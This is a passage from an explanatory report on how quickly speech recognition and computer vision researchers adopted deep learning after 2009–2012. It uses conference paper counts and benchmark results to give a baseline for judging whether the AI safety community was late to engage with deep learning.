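# How fast AI researchers and AI safety researchers turned to deep learning, 2012 to 2018

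## What is being compared, and how a field's turn to deep learning is dated

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, which learn their own representation of the data instead of using one designed by hand. Researchers took up neural networks in the 1950s and again in the 1980s, but most had moved on to other methods by the 2000s. Widespread interest returned after AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Within a few years deep learning was the leading approach in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples.

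The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations who worked between 2012 and 2018 on preventing serious harm from future advanced AI. Critics say this community was late to engage with deep learning. They argue that the evidence was public from 2012, but that people whose whole subject was the future of AI continued for years with work that had little to do with deep learning. Some direct this criticism at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for agent foundations, which is mathematical research on idealised reasoners and decision-makers. Its results are meant to apply regardless of the method used to build the AI.

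One reply, which has some merit, is that AI researchers were late too. Less than five years after the AlexNet paper, a computer vision researcher recalled in Communications of the ACM that before 2012 mainstream researchers in the field did not expect neural networks to compete with their established methods, and admitted to having been one of the sceptics. If the professionals did not anticipate deep learning's success, it seems hard to blame a small group of outsiders for not anticipating it either.

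Judging either claim requires a baseline. A four-year delay would look long if speech researchers had taken one year, but short if language researchers had taken six. "AI researchers" is also too broad a group to have a single date. According to a history of AI in Communications of the ACM, two general conferences once dominated, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread across about a dozen conferences on areas such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. A result that convinced researchers at one conference could fail to convince those at another, so each field needs its own date.

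### Neural networks and hand-designed features

A neural network consists of many small calculating units, called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next neurons. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. The neurons are arranged in layers. In a network for images, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel, the last gives the answer, and the layers between them turn the pixels into more useful features, such as edges and then shapes.

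Training is the search for good weights. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains it with handwritten digits. The weights start at random, so the first answers are guesses. The programmer feeds in an image of a 2, and the training algorithm strengthens the connections that push towards the answer "2" and weakens those that push towards other digits. Each weight w changes by −η × ∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as that weight grows, and η is a small step size. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, computes ∂E/∂w efficiently for every weight by starting at the last layer and working backwards. Each change is tiny, and a large network may need millions of them. Researchers then test the network on images not used in training, because a network that has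 only memorised its examples is of little use.

Before 2012, vision researchers mostly used hand-designed features. An expert chose which measurements of an image mattered, such as the direction of the edges in each small patch, and wrote code to compute them. A fairly simple learning method then sorted the images by these features, and the system's quality depended heavily on the expert's choice. A researcher who had spent ten years developing better features had some reason to hope that such features would continue to matter.

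Neural networks had some practical success in those years. By the mid-1990s, banks were using the networks of Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, to process cheques. Understanding AI cites an estimate that at one point they read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States. But researchers got poor results with larger and more complex images.

Researchers' doubts about deep learning were partly mathematical. In *Springtime for AI* (Scientific American, June 2016), Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, recalled that many researchers had believed training neural networks was hopeless. An algorithm that reduces a network's error step by step may stop at a "local minimum", a point where no small change reduces the error further, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Support vector machines, a popular rival method that draws the widest possible boundary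 between two classes of examples, avoid this problem because their error has only one minimum. Attempts to build large networks with more than two or three layers had also often failed. Bengio wrote that the worry about local minima ended in 2015, when he and his colleagues found that most local minima in a sufficiently large network are nearly as good as the best one. So for some years after 2012, the people who adopted deep learning could not properly explain why it worked.

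The networks of the 1990s also lacked data and computing power. A document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights, about a thousandth as many as AlexNet. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained a network of AlexNet's size.

Neural networks were also unfashionable. Bengio recalled in Scientific American that in the mid-2000s hostility to the approach made it hard to publish, and even to persuade graduate students to work on it. The former sceptic in Communications of the ACM remembered a joke about NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that having "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chance of acceptance. An MIT News explainer also dates the approach's fall from favour to the 2000s.

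Much of this scepticism was a fair reading of the evidence, given the data and computers of the time. We need to measure how long the sceptics took to look again once the evidence had changed.

### Two results on agents

The early successes of deep learning, the speech results of 2009 to 2011 and then AlexNet, were in recognition, which means assigning labels to sounds or images. Many worries about advanced AI concern agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Two results from DeepMind, a London company that Google later bought, brought deep learning to agents.

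Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward such as a game score. Researchers in this area had their own reasons to distrust neural networks. In the 1990s, TD-Gammon had used a small neural network to play backgammon at a superhuman level, but early attempts to repeat the success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many concluded that backgammon was a special case. Later work showed that a network's estimates could grow without limit when it learned this way. Most researchers then kept to simpler, linear methods with hand-designed features.

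Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) give that history in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the December 2013 preprint that revived the combination. Their network received the last four screen images of an Atari 2600 game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and estimated the future reward for each possible joystick action. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate. To keep the learning stable, it stored its past experience and trained on random samples of it. With one design for all seven games and no hand-built features, it beat every earlier learning method on six games and an expert human player on three. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) identifies this closed loop from pixels to actions as the major achievement.

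A fuller version appeared in Nature in February 2015 and covered 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that the program outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them. It played at over 75 percent of a professional human player's level on more than half of the 49 games.

AlphaGo came a year later. Go has too many possible positions for a program to search them all, and earlier programs had played only as well as amateurs. AlphaGo combined tree search, in which the program plays out possible continuations, with two deep networks. The policy network proposed promising moves, so the search could ignore most others, and the value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search did not have to run to the end of the game. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) reports that the policy network first learned from 30 million moves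 by human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time, against a previous record of 44 percent. It then improved by playing against versions of itself.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), published in Nature in January 2016, reported that AlphaGo had won 99.8 percent of its games against other Go programs and beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Experts had thought a program that could beat a top professional was at least another ten years away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*).

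AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, and people drew different lessons from such combinations. A symbolic researcher could point to the search tree as a success for symbolic AI, the tradition that builds AI on explicit rules, logic and search instead of learning from data. But Silver and colleagues found that the networks alone, without search, played about as well as the best earlier programs that relied on it.

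### Deciding results, dates and lags

The former sceptic in Communications of the ACM once told Hinton that vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used themselves before they were convinced. Computer vision was a task field, meaning a field judged by scores on fixed tasks, such as recognising speech or labelling images. In such a field it makes sense to look for a deciding result, the first to beat established methods by a margin that the field's members could not ignore.

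This report dates a field's response to deep learning in two ways. The recognition date is when leading members of the field said publicly that deep learning had changed it. The majority date is when more than half of the field's new research used deep learning. A lag is the time from a stated starting result to either date.

In an invented field devoted to recognising birdsong, a deep network cuts the error on the standard test from 30 percent to 20 in June 2010. The best groups had previously cut it by about one point a year. In December 2012 the best-known professor in the subject says in a lecture that deep learning has changed the field. The share of new papers that use deep learning is 5 percent in 2010, 15 percent in 2011, 30 percent in 2012, 45 percent in 2013 and 60 percent in 2014. Counting from the June 2010 result, the lag to recognition is two and a half years, and the lag to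 a majority of new papers is about four.

Suppose a student had published a smaller success in June 2008. Measured from that date, the same field's lags would be four and a half years and about six years, even though nobody in the field had behaved differently. A lag is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which result it is measured from.

Which result started a field's turn to deep learning can be disputed. The usual choice for computer vision is AlexNet, a convolutional network. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* objects to the claim that vision researchers had largely forsaken such networks until 2012, and cites a 2011 traffic-sign contest in which convolutional networks made half as many errors as humans. The objection has some merit as history, but it is weaker evidence about which result turned the field. That depends on what the field's members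 could not ignore, and an impressive win on a task few of them worked on may not have been enough.

The majority date is hard to establish because few people have read every paper at a conference to see which methods it used. An easier measure is a title count, the share of a conference's papers whose titles contain deep learning keywords. It understates use, because authors stop mentioning a method in their titles once they consider it ordinary. If only 25 percent of the birdsong titles in 2014 mentioned deep learning, a reader who relied on titles alone would put the majority date years too late.

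Safety research was not a task field in this sense, so its lag has to be measured from a result in another field. The choice of result can move the starting date by more than three years. Critics who choose AlexNet start in October 2012. Someone who thinks that only agents were relevant to the safety problem could start with the Atari preprint of December 2013, or even with the Lee Sedol match of March 2016.

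### What it means to accept deep learning

A researcher can accept deep learning as a useful tool for certain jobs. Accepting it as the field's main method is a larger step, because it changes what students learn and what reviewers expect. A researcher can also come to see it as a likely route to general AI, meaning a machine that can perform the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. A field can reach the first view years before the third, and many of its members may never need the third.

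One reader who commented on the Understanding AI article had worked for more than 30 years in areas related to symbolic AI and had never thought neural networks could do anything beyond character recognition. This reader accepted them only as a narrow tool. Even after winning the Seoul match in 2016, DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that general AI was "still a long way" off, although Google already used deep networks for image recognition, speech recognition and search ranking. That statement was about how far off general AI was, and someone could agree with it while still thinking deep learning was the likely route. DeepMind itself had pursued general-purpose learning systems since its founding in 2010.

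The majority date marks when most researchers in a field used deep learning as a main method. It doesn't show how many of them thought the method would lead to general AI. A speech researcher, for example, could switch because deep learning lowered the error rate on recorded conversations, without needing to consider that question. A recognition date helps only if the leaders who spoke up addressed it.

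A lower error rate gave safety researchers less reason to turn to deep learning than it gave speech researchers. Their case for studying it depended mostly on whether future advanced systems would be built with it, which was harder to conclude from an image contest. This makes a slower turn easier to excuse, but judging where AI was heading was part of the safety community's job, as it never was for speech researchers. A safety researcher could also accept that deep learning was the likely route to advanced AI and still choose to work on something else, believing such systems would be too hard to make safe.

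## Speech recognition, 2009 to 2015

Speech researchers began turning to deep learning before AlexNet, and they had already tried neural networks once. Speech recognition was a task field, and researchers usually scored systems by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

### The older method and the part that changed

By 2009 most speech recognisers shared a basic design. They cut a recording into frames of about a hundredth of a second and reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers describing its sound. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treated speech as a sequence of hidden states, each roughly a piece of a speech sound. The number of frames in a state could vary, which allowed for fast and slow speakers.

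To choose between possible sequences, the program scored how well each state matched each frame. It used a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which described the frames typical of each state as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. One Microsoft system had 9,304 states with 40 clusters each. A decoder then combined the scores with a language model's estimates of how likely words are to follow one another, and searched for the most probable sentence.

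*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains why mixtures are an inefficient way to model speech. A speaker produces sound by varying a fairly small number of things, so the measurements in a stretch of speech follow a simpler pattern than their number suggests. Mixtures need many parameters to describe such a simple pattern. For points close to the surface of a sphere, for example, a suitable model needs only a few parameters, while a mixture of simple clusters needs a great many. Mixtures also gained little from being given several neighbouring frames at once, whereas a neural network could take in 11 or more and learn which combinations mattered.

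The network took over only the scoring. It gave the probability of each state given the sound, but the HMM required the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

The term p(sound) is the same for every state, so the program can ignore it and just divide each network output by how often that state occurs in the training data. Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 0.6 and state B 0.3, but A makes up 30 percent of the training frames and B 10 percent. Their scores are 2 and 3, so B is the better match for the sound.

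This let companies switch without replacing the decoder software they had spent heavily on. Deng (2016), in *Deep learning*, recalls that Microsoft's researchers gave the network one output for each state of the existing system partly to protect that investment, and then found that the choice also made the network more accurate. The old GMM system supplied the training labels. It marked which state each frame of recorded speech belonged to, and the network learned to predict those labels.

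Speed was a possible obstacle, because a deep network uses nearly all its weights on every frame. Hinton and colleagues report that one system at first took 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds, with no loss of accuracy, by storing the weights less precisely and using faster processor instructions. Training still took a lot of computation and was hard to spread across many machines.

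### The first attempt, in the 1990s

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, several groups built neural networks for speech. *Industrial Impact of Deep Learning* (Deng, 2014) lists examples starting in 1987, including a 1993 paper by Nelson Morgan, Hervé Bourlard and colleagues on hybrid systems. In these hybrids, as in the later systems, a network scored the states and an HMM handled the timing. A speech researcher in 2009 could reasonably think that the field had tested this idea and found it inadequate.

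The early networks usually had a single hidden layer between input and output. They also had only 100 to 200 outputs, compared with 1,000 to 30,000 in the later ones, because they ignored how a speech sound changes with its neighbours. The computers and training methods of the time could not handle more layers, and according to Hinton and colleagues, a single layer did not improve accuracy enough to make the networks a serious alternative to GMMs. Neural networks were still used, mainly to produce extra input features for GMM systems.

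Most speech researchers who understood these difficulties moved on to other methods. Some, including Deng, built detailed probabilistic models of how people produce speech. His group's model was accurate on a small test but too slow for Microsoft to use in a product, which Deng called "very frustrating" in his slides.

### From Toronto to Switchboard

Microsoft was therefore looking for something new when Hinton visited its research lab in 2009. At Toronto, he and his students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl had trained speech networks with up to eight hidden layers. They used a 2006 method called pre-training, in which each layer learns patterns in unlabelled data to give the network sensible starting weights for ordinary training.

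They tested the networks on TIMIT, a small collection of recordings with about three hours of training speech. Deng gives the networks' error rate for recognising individual speech sounds as 23.4 percent, against 24.8 percent for his own group's model. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) call this only slightly better in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*. Another team reached a similar improvement with conventional techniques at about the same time, and gains on TIMIT often failed to carry over to larger tasks, so nobody had to change methods because of this result.

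Microsoft's researchers were more interested in the kinds of mistakes the network made. It did worse than Deng's model on short vowels but much better on most other sounds, which encouraged the company to invest.

Other researchers were less impressed. Deng, Hinton and Dong Yu of Microsoft organised a workshop on deep learning for speech at the NIPS conference in December 2009. In his slides, Deng quotes one invited researcher as replying that the workshop was not worth flying to Vancouver for, and another as calling the approach "a crazy idea". He told these stories five years later, after he had won the argument, and did not name the researchers, but his account fits the record of the 1990s.

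In 2010 the Toronto and Microsoft researchers moved to a practical task, recognizing spoken queries to Bing's mobile search. Trained on 24 hours of speech, their network got 30.4 percent of sentences wrong, compared with 36.2 percent for a strong GMM system. Deng dates the real impact of neural networks on speech recognition to 2010. But the recordings came from Microsoft's own service, which made it harder for rival laboratories to compare results.

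Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, was a public benchmark. In the Interspeech paper *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported that a deep network had cut the word error rate on its main test by about a third, from 27.4 percent to 18.5 percent. They used the voice search recipe unchanged and trained on 309 hours of speech. A GMM system needed 2,000 hours, adjustments for each speaker and several passes over every recording to do about as well.

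Hinton and colleagues also list results for simpler networks on the same test, which help explain why neural networks failed in the 1990s. A network with one hidden layer got 29.4 percent of words wrong, which was worse than the GMM. Adding the neighbouring frames reduced this to 25.7 percent. Using seven hidden layers, with about the same total number of weights, reduced it to 19.6 percent, and most of the remaining gain came from better training labels. A single layer therefore offered only a modest improvement even with the data and computers of 2011, which suggests that the researchers who gave up on such networks in the 1990s had not misjudged them by much.

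### The joint paper and the first products

The 2012 paper by Hinton and colleagues presented the shared views of four groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, in a magazine read across signal processing. It compared the new method with the old one on five tasks and reported that the new one was better. The paper mattered to the field because researchers at three of the largest speech laboratories were endorsing the new method.

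| Task | Hours of training speech for the network | GMM error rate | Deep network error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Bing voice search (sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

The gains varied by task. On broadcast news, the network made only about 7 percent fewer errors than IBM's highly tuned GMM system, so researchers who worked only on that task had less reason to switch quickly. On Google Voice Input, the network made fewer errors than the GMM even though the GMM had been trained on far more speech.

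The paper also made the method look less exotic. Pre-training had started the revival, but the four groups now thought most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and a larger set of outputs. With enough labelled speech and careful starting weights, a laboratory could largely do without pre-training. The groups expected the gap between networks and mixtures to keep growing.

Companies began using neural networks for speech recognition while academics were still discussing them. In a December 2012 keynote, Yu (2012) cited press reports that Google was using them in voice search and Microsoft in a service for indexing audio and video. In Microsoft's tests, that service made 10 to 20 percent fewer errors and took about 30 percent less processing time than the best GMM systems. Deng lists IBM, Nuance, Baidu and the Chinese company iFlytek among the others that took up the approach.

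### Dating the change

The 2011 Switchboard result is the most likely to have convinced speech researchers, since the TIMIT margin was too small and the voice search test was not public. In *An Overview of Acoustic Modeling Techniques from ICASSP 2012*, Sainath (2012) described deep networks as a popular topic in the speech community and gave the improvement of over 30 percent on Switchboard as her example. ICASSP, a large annual conference on signal processing, was held in March that year, months after the Switchboard paper.

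Interest then grew quickly. The blog post *Deep Thoughts on ICASSP 2013* (2013) describes deep networks as a hot topic at Interspeech in 2012 and "even hotter" the following spring. Hinton gave the first plenary talk at ICASSP 2013. Sessions on neural networks followed, including a special session organised by Deng, Hinton and Brian Kingsbury of IBM. Some were so full that people sat in the aisles. The blogger doubted that deep learning would solve every problem, but thought speech researchers should not ignore it because so many groups were seeing similar gains.

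Deng and colleagues wrote in their overview of the special session that the new networks had completely changed the conventional wisdom about how to prepare speech for a recogniser. GMM systems worked best when engineers first transformed the sound into largely uncorrelated numbers, but deep networks did better with something closer to the raw spectrum. As a result, some of the craft speech engineers had built up over many years lost its value. Later that year, Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the total reduction in Switchboard errors at over 40 percent and called it arguably the largest gain from any single technology in speech recognition.

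By September 2014, Deng could describe industry's switch to deep learning as complete. The abstract of his Interspeech keynote that month, *Achievements and challenges of deep learning* (Deng, 2014), refers to "across-the-board, industry-wide deployment".

The field's leaders had made their main public statement well before that, in the joint paper of November 2012, and that month is the most reasonable recognition date. One could object that its authors were promoting their own work, and that they still described GMMs as the basis of most current systems. A stricter reader might prefer May 2013, six months later, when the crowds at ICASSP showed that interest had spread well beyond the four groups. The lag to November 2012 was a little over a year from the Switchboard paper, or about three years from the workshop of December 2009.

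The date by which a majority had turned to deep learning is less certain. Sainath, reporting on Interspeech 2015 in the SLTC Newsletter (2015), a bulletin for speech and language researchers, counted more than 75 papers on neural networks, up from the year before. The organisers reported 1,458 submissions in a letter posted by the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2015). The blogger at ICASSP 2013 gave an acceptance rate of 52 percent for both ICASSP and Interspeech. If Interspeech accepted papers at the same rate in 2015, it accepted about 760, of which roughly 10 percent were on neural networks.

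That is far from a majority, but Interspeech also covers subjects such as phonetics and speech synthesis, so its total number of papers is a poor base for measuring the share of speech recognition work that used neural networks. The count also seems to come from sessions devoted to neural networks, so it probably missed papers in other sessions. In acoustic modelling, the part of a recogniser that the GMM used to handle, Sainath reported very few papers that did not use neural networks. Even a session on novel approaches consisted mostly of neural network papers. She gave an impression rather than a percentage, and she worked on neural networks herself, but her description makes a share below half seem unlikely.

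Acoustic modelling had therefore passed its majority date by September 2015 at the latest, about four years after the Switchboard paper. It may well have done so in 2013 or 2014, but full lecture rooms are only evidence of interest in the method and don't show how many people were already using it. Language modelling was moving more slowly, with only one of its three sessions in 2015 devoted to neural networks. The conference figures are too rough to support a majority date for speech research as a whole.

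## Computer vision, 2012 to 2016

Deep networks had their breakthrough in computer vision in October 2012, in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest in which programs had to name the object in a photograph. Several companies were already using deep networks for speech.

### The contest and the features that had led it

The ImageNet contest grew out of PASCAL VOC, an older competition with 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cows and sofas. PASCAL's 2010 collection had 19,737 images, while the ImageNet contest began that year with 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

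The organisers gathered new photographs for the test and kept the labels secret. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images, submitted answers for the test images and learned their scores only when the competition closed. A workshop at one of the field's main conferences followed. Each photograph had one official label but could show several objects, so a program could make five guesses. The top-5 error rate is the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

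Until 2012 the leading entries used hand-designed features. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues credit two kinds, SIFT and HOG, with much of the previous decade's progress in visual recognition (*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, 2013). Both divide part of an image into blocks and record how strongly the edges in each block run in each direction. Contest teams took such measurements all over a photograph and condensed them into one long list of numbers for a classifier. For this they often used the Fisher vector, which records how an image's measurements differ from typical ones.

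These methods were improving slowly. The best entry in 2010 had a top-5 error rate of 28.2 percent, and the best result anyone had since published on the same test images was 25.7 percent.

### AlexNet's margin

AlexNet got 17.0 percent of those 2010 images wrong. In the 2012 contest its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which averaged the predictions of several classifiers built on Fisher vectors.

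AlexNet was a convolutional network. Its early layers used small filters, each of which responded to a pattern in a patch of the image, and applied the same filter at every position. This required far fewer weights than connecting every neuron to every pixel, and it suited photographs, where an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. After training, many filters in the first layer detected edges, much like the filters experts had designed by hand.

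*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors made for video games. With so many weights, the network could easily have memorised its training images, so the team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of them and used dropout, switching off a random half of the neurons in two of the layers at each step.

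The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger set of about 15 million ImageNet pictures. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's own images gave an error rate of 16.4 percent. That is the fairest comparison with the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers, and the gap is still almost ten points. A single network got 18.2 percent wrong, so neither the averaging nor the extra pictures can explain most of the lead.

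The result was hard for sceptics to dismiss because the organisers had done the scoring, on labels that no team had seen, and vision researchers cared about the task. Neural networks already held records on small collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but according to the former sceptic in Communications of the ACM, the field regarded those as "toy datasets". Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported an advantage on a harder test with 10,184 categories instead of 1,000, where their top-5 error rate was 40.9 percent, against a previous best of 60.9 percent.

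### Resistance before and after the contest

Earlier in 2012, Yann LeCun complained about the reviews of a convolutional network paper he had submitted to CVPR, the leading computer vision conference. Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled in a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper that CVPR had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so "provided no insight into how to design a vision system".

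This account of the reviewers' reasons comes from the winning side, and many authors besides LeCun had complaints. Khosla, Hoiem and Belongie, in *Analysis of Reviews for CVPR 2012*, mention a survey after the previous year's conference in which a relatively large number of people were concerned about review quality. A poor review was therefore weak evidence of prejudice against neural networks. The reason that Krizhevsky and colleagues give is stronger evidence, because a reviewer who held that view would have rejected the paper however good its scores were.

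Vision researchers showed the same attitude in October 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at the contest's workshop in Florence. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports one vision researcher's account of the session. In this account, the leading figures in the room objected that the method could not work for other kinds of recognition, and were shaken to see "ten years of intelligence, fine-tuning, and sophistication" more or less thrown away. They believed a researcher should be able to explain why each part of a system was there. Someone asked whether the network's answer would stay the same if the image moved, and LeCun answered for Krizhevsky. When Fei-Fei Li, whose group had built ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these models really differed from his own of the 1980s, he said they were exactly the same.

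The researcher spoke anonymously more than five years later and misremembered some of the error rates, so the dialogue may not be exact. But others who were active at the time also remember an argument. The former sceptic in Communications of the ACM is Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, a prominent vision researcher who attended the workshop. He recalls that the results impressed everyone, but that people doubted how general they were. They wondered whether the method would extend from labelling whole images to finding objects within them, and whether other groups could repeat the result or it was fragile. They also asked what guaranteed that the training algorithm, which could only find local minima, would find good ones.

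These were reasonable questions about one team's single result, and the one about finding objects was perhaps the hardest. A program can label a photograph "cow" partly because it shows a green field, but a detector has to mark where each cow is. PASCAL VOC, the standard benchmark for detection, also had far too few labelled images to train a network of AlexNet's size.

### R-CNN and the PASCAL benchmark

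Girshick, Malik and two Berkeley colleagues answered the question about detection in November 2013. Their paper begins with the dispute at the workshop, which they reduce to whether AlexNet's success at labelling images would carry over to detecting objects on PASCAL VOC. Progress on that benchmark had been slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining existing systems.

Their system, R-CNN, started with an existing program that picked out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object of any kind. It stretched or squeezed each region to 227 by 227 pixels and passed it through a network with AlexNet's design, which turned it into 4,096 numbers. A support vector machine for each kind of object then scored the region using those numbers. When high-scoring regions overlapped heavily, the system kept only the one with the highest score.

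Because labelled images were scarce, the team first trained the network on the ImageNet contest data, which had plenty of labels but did not mark where the objects were. They then trained it further on the PASCAL images. This second stage, called fine-tuning, added 8 percentage points to the score.

Detection researchers scored programs by mean average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms, averaged over all the kinds of object. On the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN scored 53.7 percent, compared with 40.4 for the previous leader and 33.4 for the popular "deformable part models", which were built on HOG features. The closest comparison is with a system that scored 35.1 percent, because it started from the same proposed regions but described them with hand-designed features. Most of the difference of almost 19 points must have come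 from the features and the classifiers trained on them. On the 2012 version, R-CNN scored 53.3 percent, a relative improvement of more than 30 percent over the previous best.

The gain from switching varied by type of object. The score for birds doubled, from 25.9 percent for the best earlier system to 53.0 percent, but the score for bottles rose only from 35.5 to 35.9 percent.

R-CNN also helped show that other groups could repeat AlexNet's success. The Berkeley team had retrained the network with their own open-source software, and its error rate with one guess per image was only 2.2 percentage points higher than the original's. Another group built on AlexNet and improved on it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which appeared the same month as R-CNN. Girshick and colleagues also compared R-CNN with entries from the first ImageNet detection contest, held in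 2013. Most of these entries already used convolutional networks, though with very mixed results.

Malik writes that the evidence was quite clear "within a year or two" of the workshop, and cites R-CNN as his example. R-CNN was his own group's work, but he had also been one of the doubters, and the R-CNN scores came from PASCAL's evaluation server.

None of this answered the objection that nobody could explain what the networks were doing, but researchers mostly adopted them anyway. Pascal Fua, a vision researcher at EPFL in Lausanne, told RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* (2020) that as a doctoral student he had heard that neural networks did not work and that he should not touch them. So he knew little about them when his world "shook in 2012". "We were the dinosaurs," he said. After a couple of difficult years, he and his colleagues learned to build their older knowledge of geometry into deep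 networks.

### Counting the papers

Memories like these can show how the change felt, but not how many researchers had switched. Pont-Tuset, a vision researcher then in Zürich, wrote a short program to count deep learning papers at CVPR, held every June, and ICCV, held every second December. It counted a paper once if its title contained any of the terms "deep", "cnn", "convolutional" or "neural network".

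| Conference | Titles with a keyword | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2013 | 4 | 471 | 0.85% |
| ICCV 2013 | 7 | 455 | 1.54% |
| CVPR 2014 | 20 | 540 | 3.70% |
| CVPR 2015 | 87 | 602 | 14.45% |
| ICCV 2015 | 76 | 526 | 14.45% |
| CVPR 2016 | 151 | 643 | 23.48% |

Researchers usually submit to CVPR about seven months in advance, so those who presented in June 2013 had finished their papers within weeks of the Florence workshop. The 0.85 percent therefore measures the field before AlexNet. Because of the same delay, researchers did not have time to respond to R-CNN until CVPR 2015, where the share almost quadrupled.

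After ICCV 2015, Pont-Tuset wondered whether growth had stopped. When it resumed in 2016, he suggested that deep learning might have saturated classic areas such as object detection and was spreading to other topics. The blog post *ICCV 2015* supports this. It describes a field long split between recognition and geometry, which involves measuring real-world distances and shapes from images, and says convolutional networks were now being used for both.

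Counting titles underestimates the use of deep learning. The R-CNN paper, which appeared at CVPR 2014, has none of the four keywords in its title, so the program missed one of the most important deep learning papers of the period. It would also have missed any title that used the common abbreviation "ConvNet", and any paper in which a network was one component among several. The program could occasionally have counted a paper that did not use deep learning, since "convolutional" and "deep" have other uses, but this probably affected few titles.

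A count based on abstracts or full texts would show how many papers used neural networks, but nobody seems to have published one for these conferences. The nearest substitute is Feigin's impression, in *Reflections on CVPR 2015* (2015), that at least 75 percent of the papers used neural networks or were about them. He added that even papers that seemed to be about something else often used a network. If he was right, only about one in five of the neural-network papers had a keyword in its title. However, he had not counted them, and attendees see only part of a conference, probably the more fashionable part.

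The title counts at least narrow down when deep learning reached a majority at CVPR. For most CVPR 2014 papers to have used deep learning, more than nine in ten of those that used it would have had to lack all four keywords in their titles, which is hard to believe. The required share falls to about seven in ten for CVPR 2015, which is plausible given Feigin's impression, and to a little over half for CVPR 2016.

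### Dates for computer vision

AlexNet's win in October 2012 was the deciding result. Malik recalls that both sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories after the Florence meeting to test the method, which suggests that they could not ignore it. One could argue for R-CNN instead, because many researchers held back until they saw it.

The recognition date is harder to choose. LeCun (2013) told a CVPR workshop in June 2013 that feature learning had "caused revolutions" in several areas, including object recognition, but he had been saying such things for years. November 2013 is a better choice, because Malik, a leading member of the old mainstream, then put his name to the claim that convolutional networks gave "dramatically higher" detection scores than systems built on HOG-like features. That claim covered only detection, and a stricter standard could require a statement about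 the whole field. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton made one in Nature in 2015, when they wrote that AlexNet had brought about the "rapid adoption of deep learning by the computer vision community", but all three were long-standing advocates. The November 2013 date gives a recognition lag of thirteen months.

The best estimate of the majority date is June 2015, two years and eight months after AlexNet. This estimate relies on the title counts and one attendee's impression, so it could be off by a year. June 2016 is a safer estimate for readers who distrust the impression. Krizhevsky and colleagues remember the field switching faster, "over the next year or two", but a majority by October 2014 is hard to reconcile with the 3.70 percent of titles at CVPR in June 2014.

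## Natural language processing, 2013 to 2018

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) build programs that work with human language, for example to translate a text, find the names in it or answer questions about it. NLP was a task field, like speech recognition and computer vision, and its researchers had competed on shared benchmarks since the 1990s. But no single result turned them to deep learning the way AlexNet turned vision researchers.

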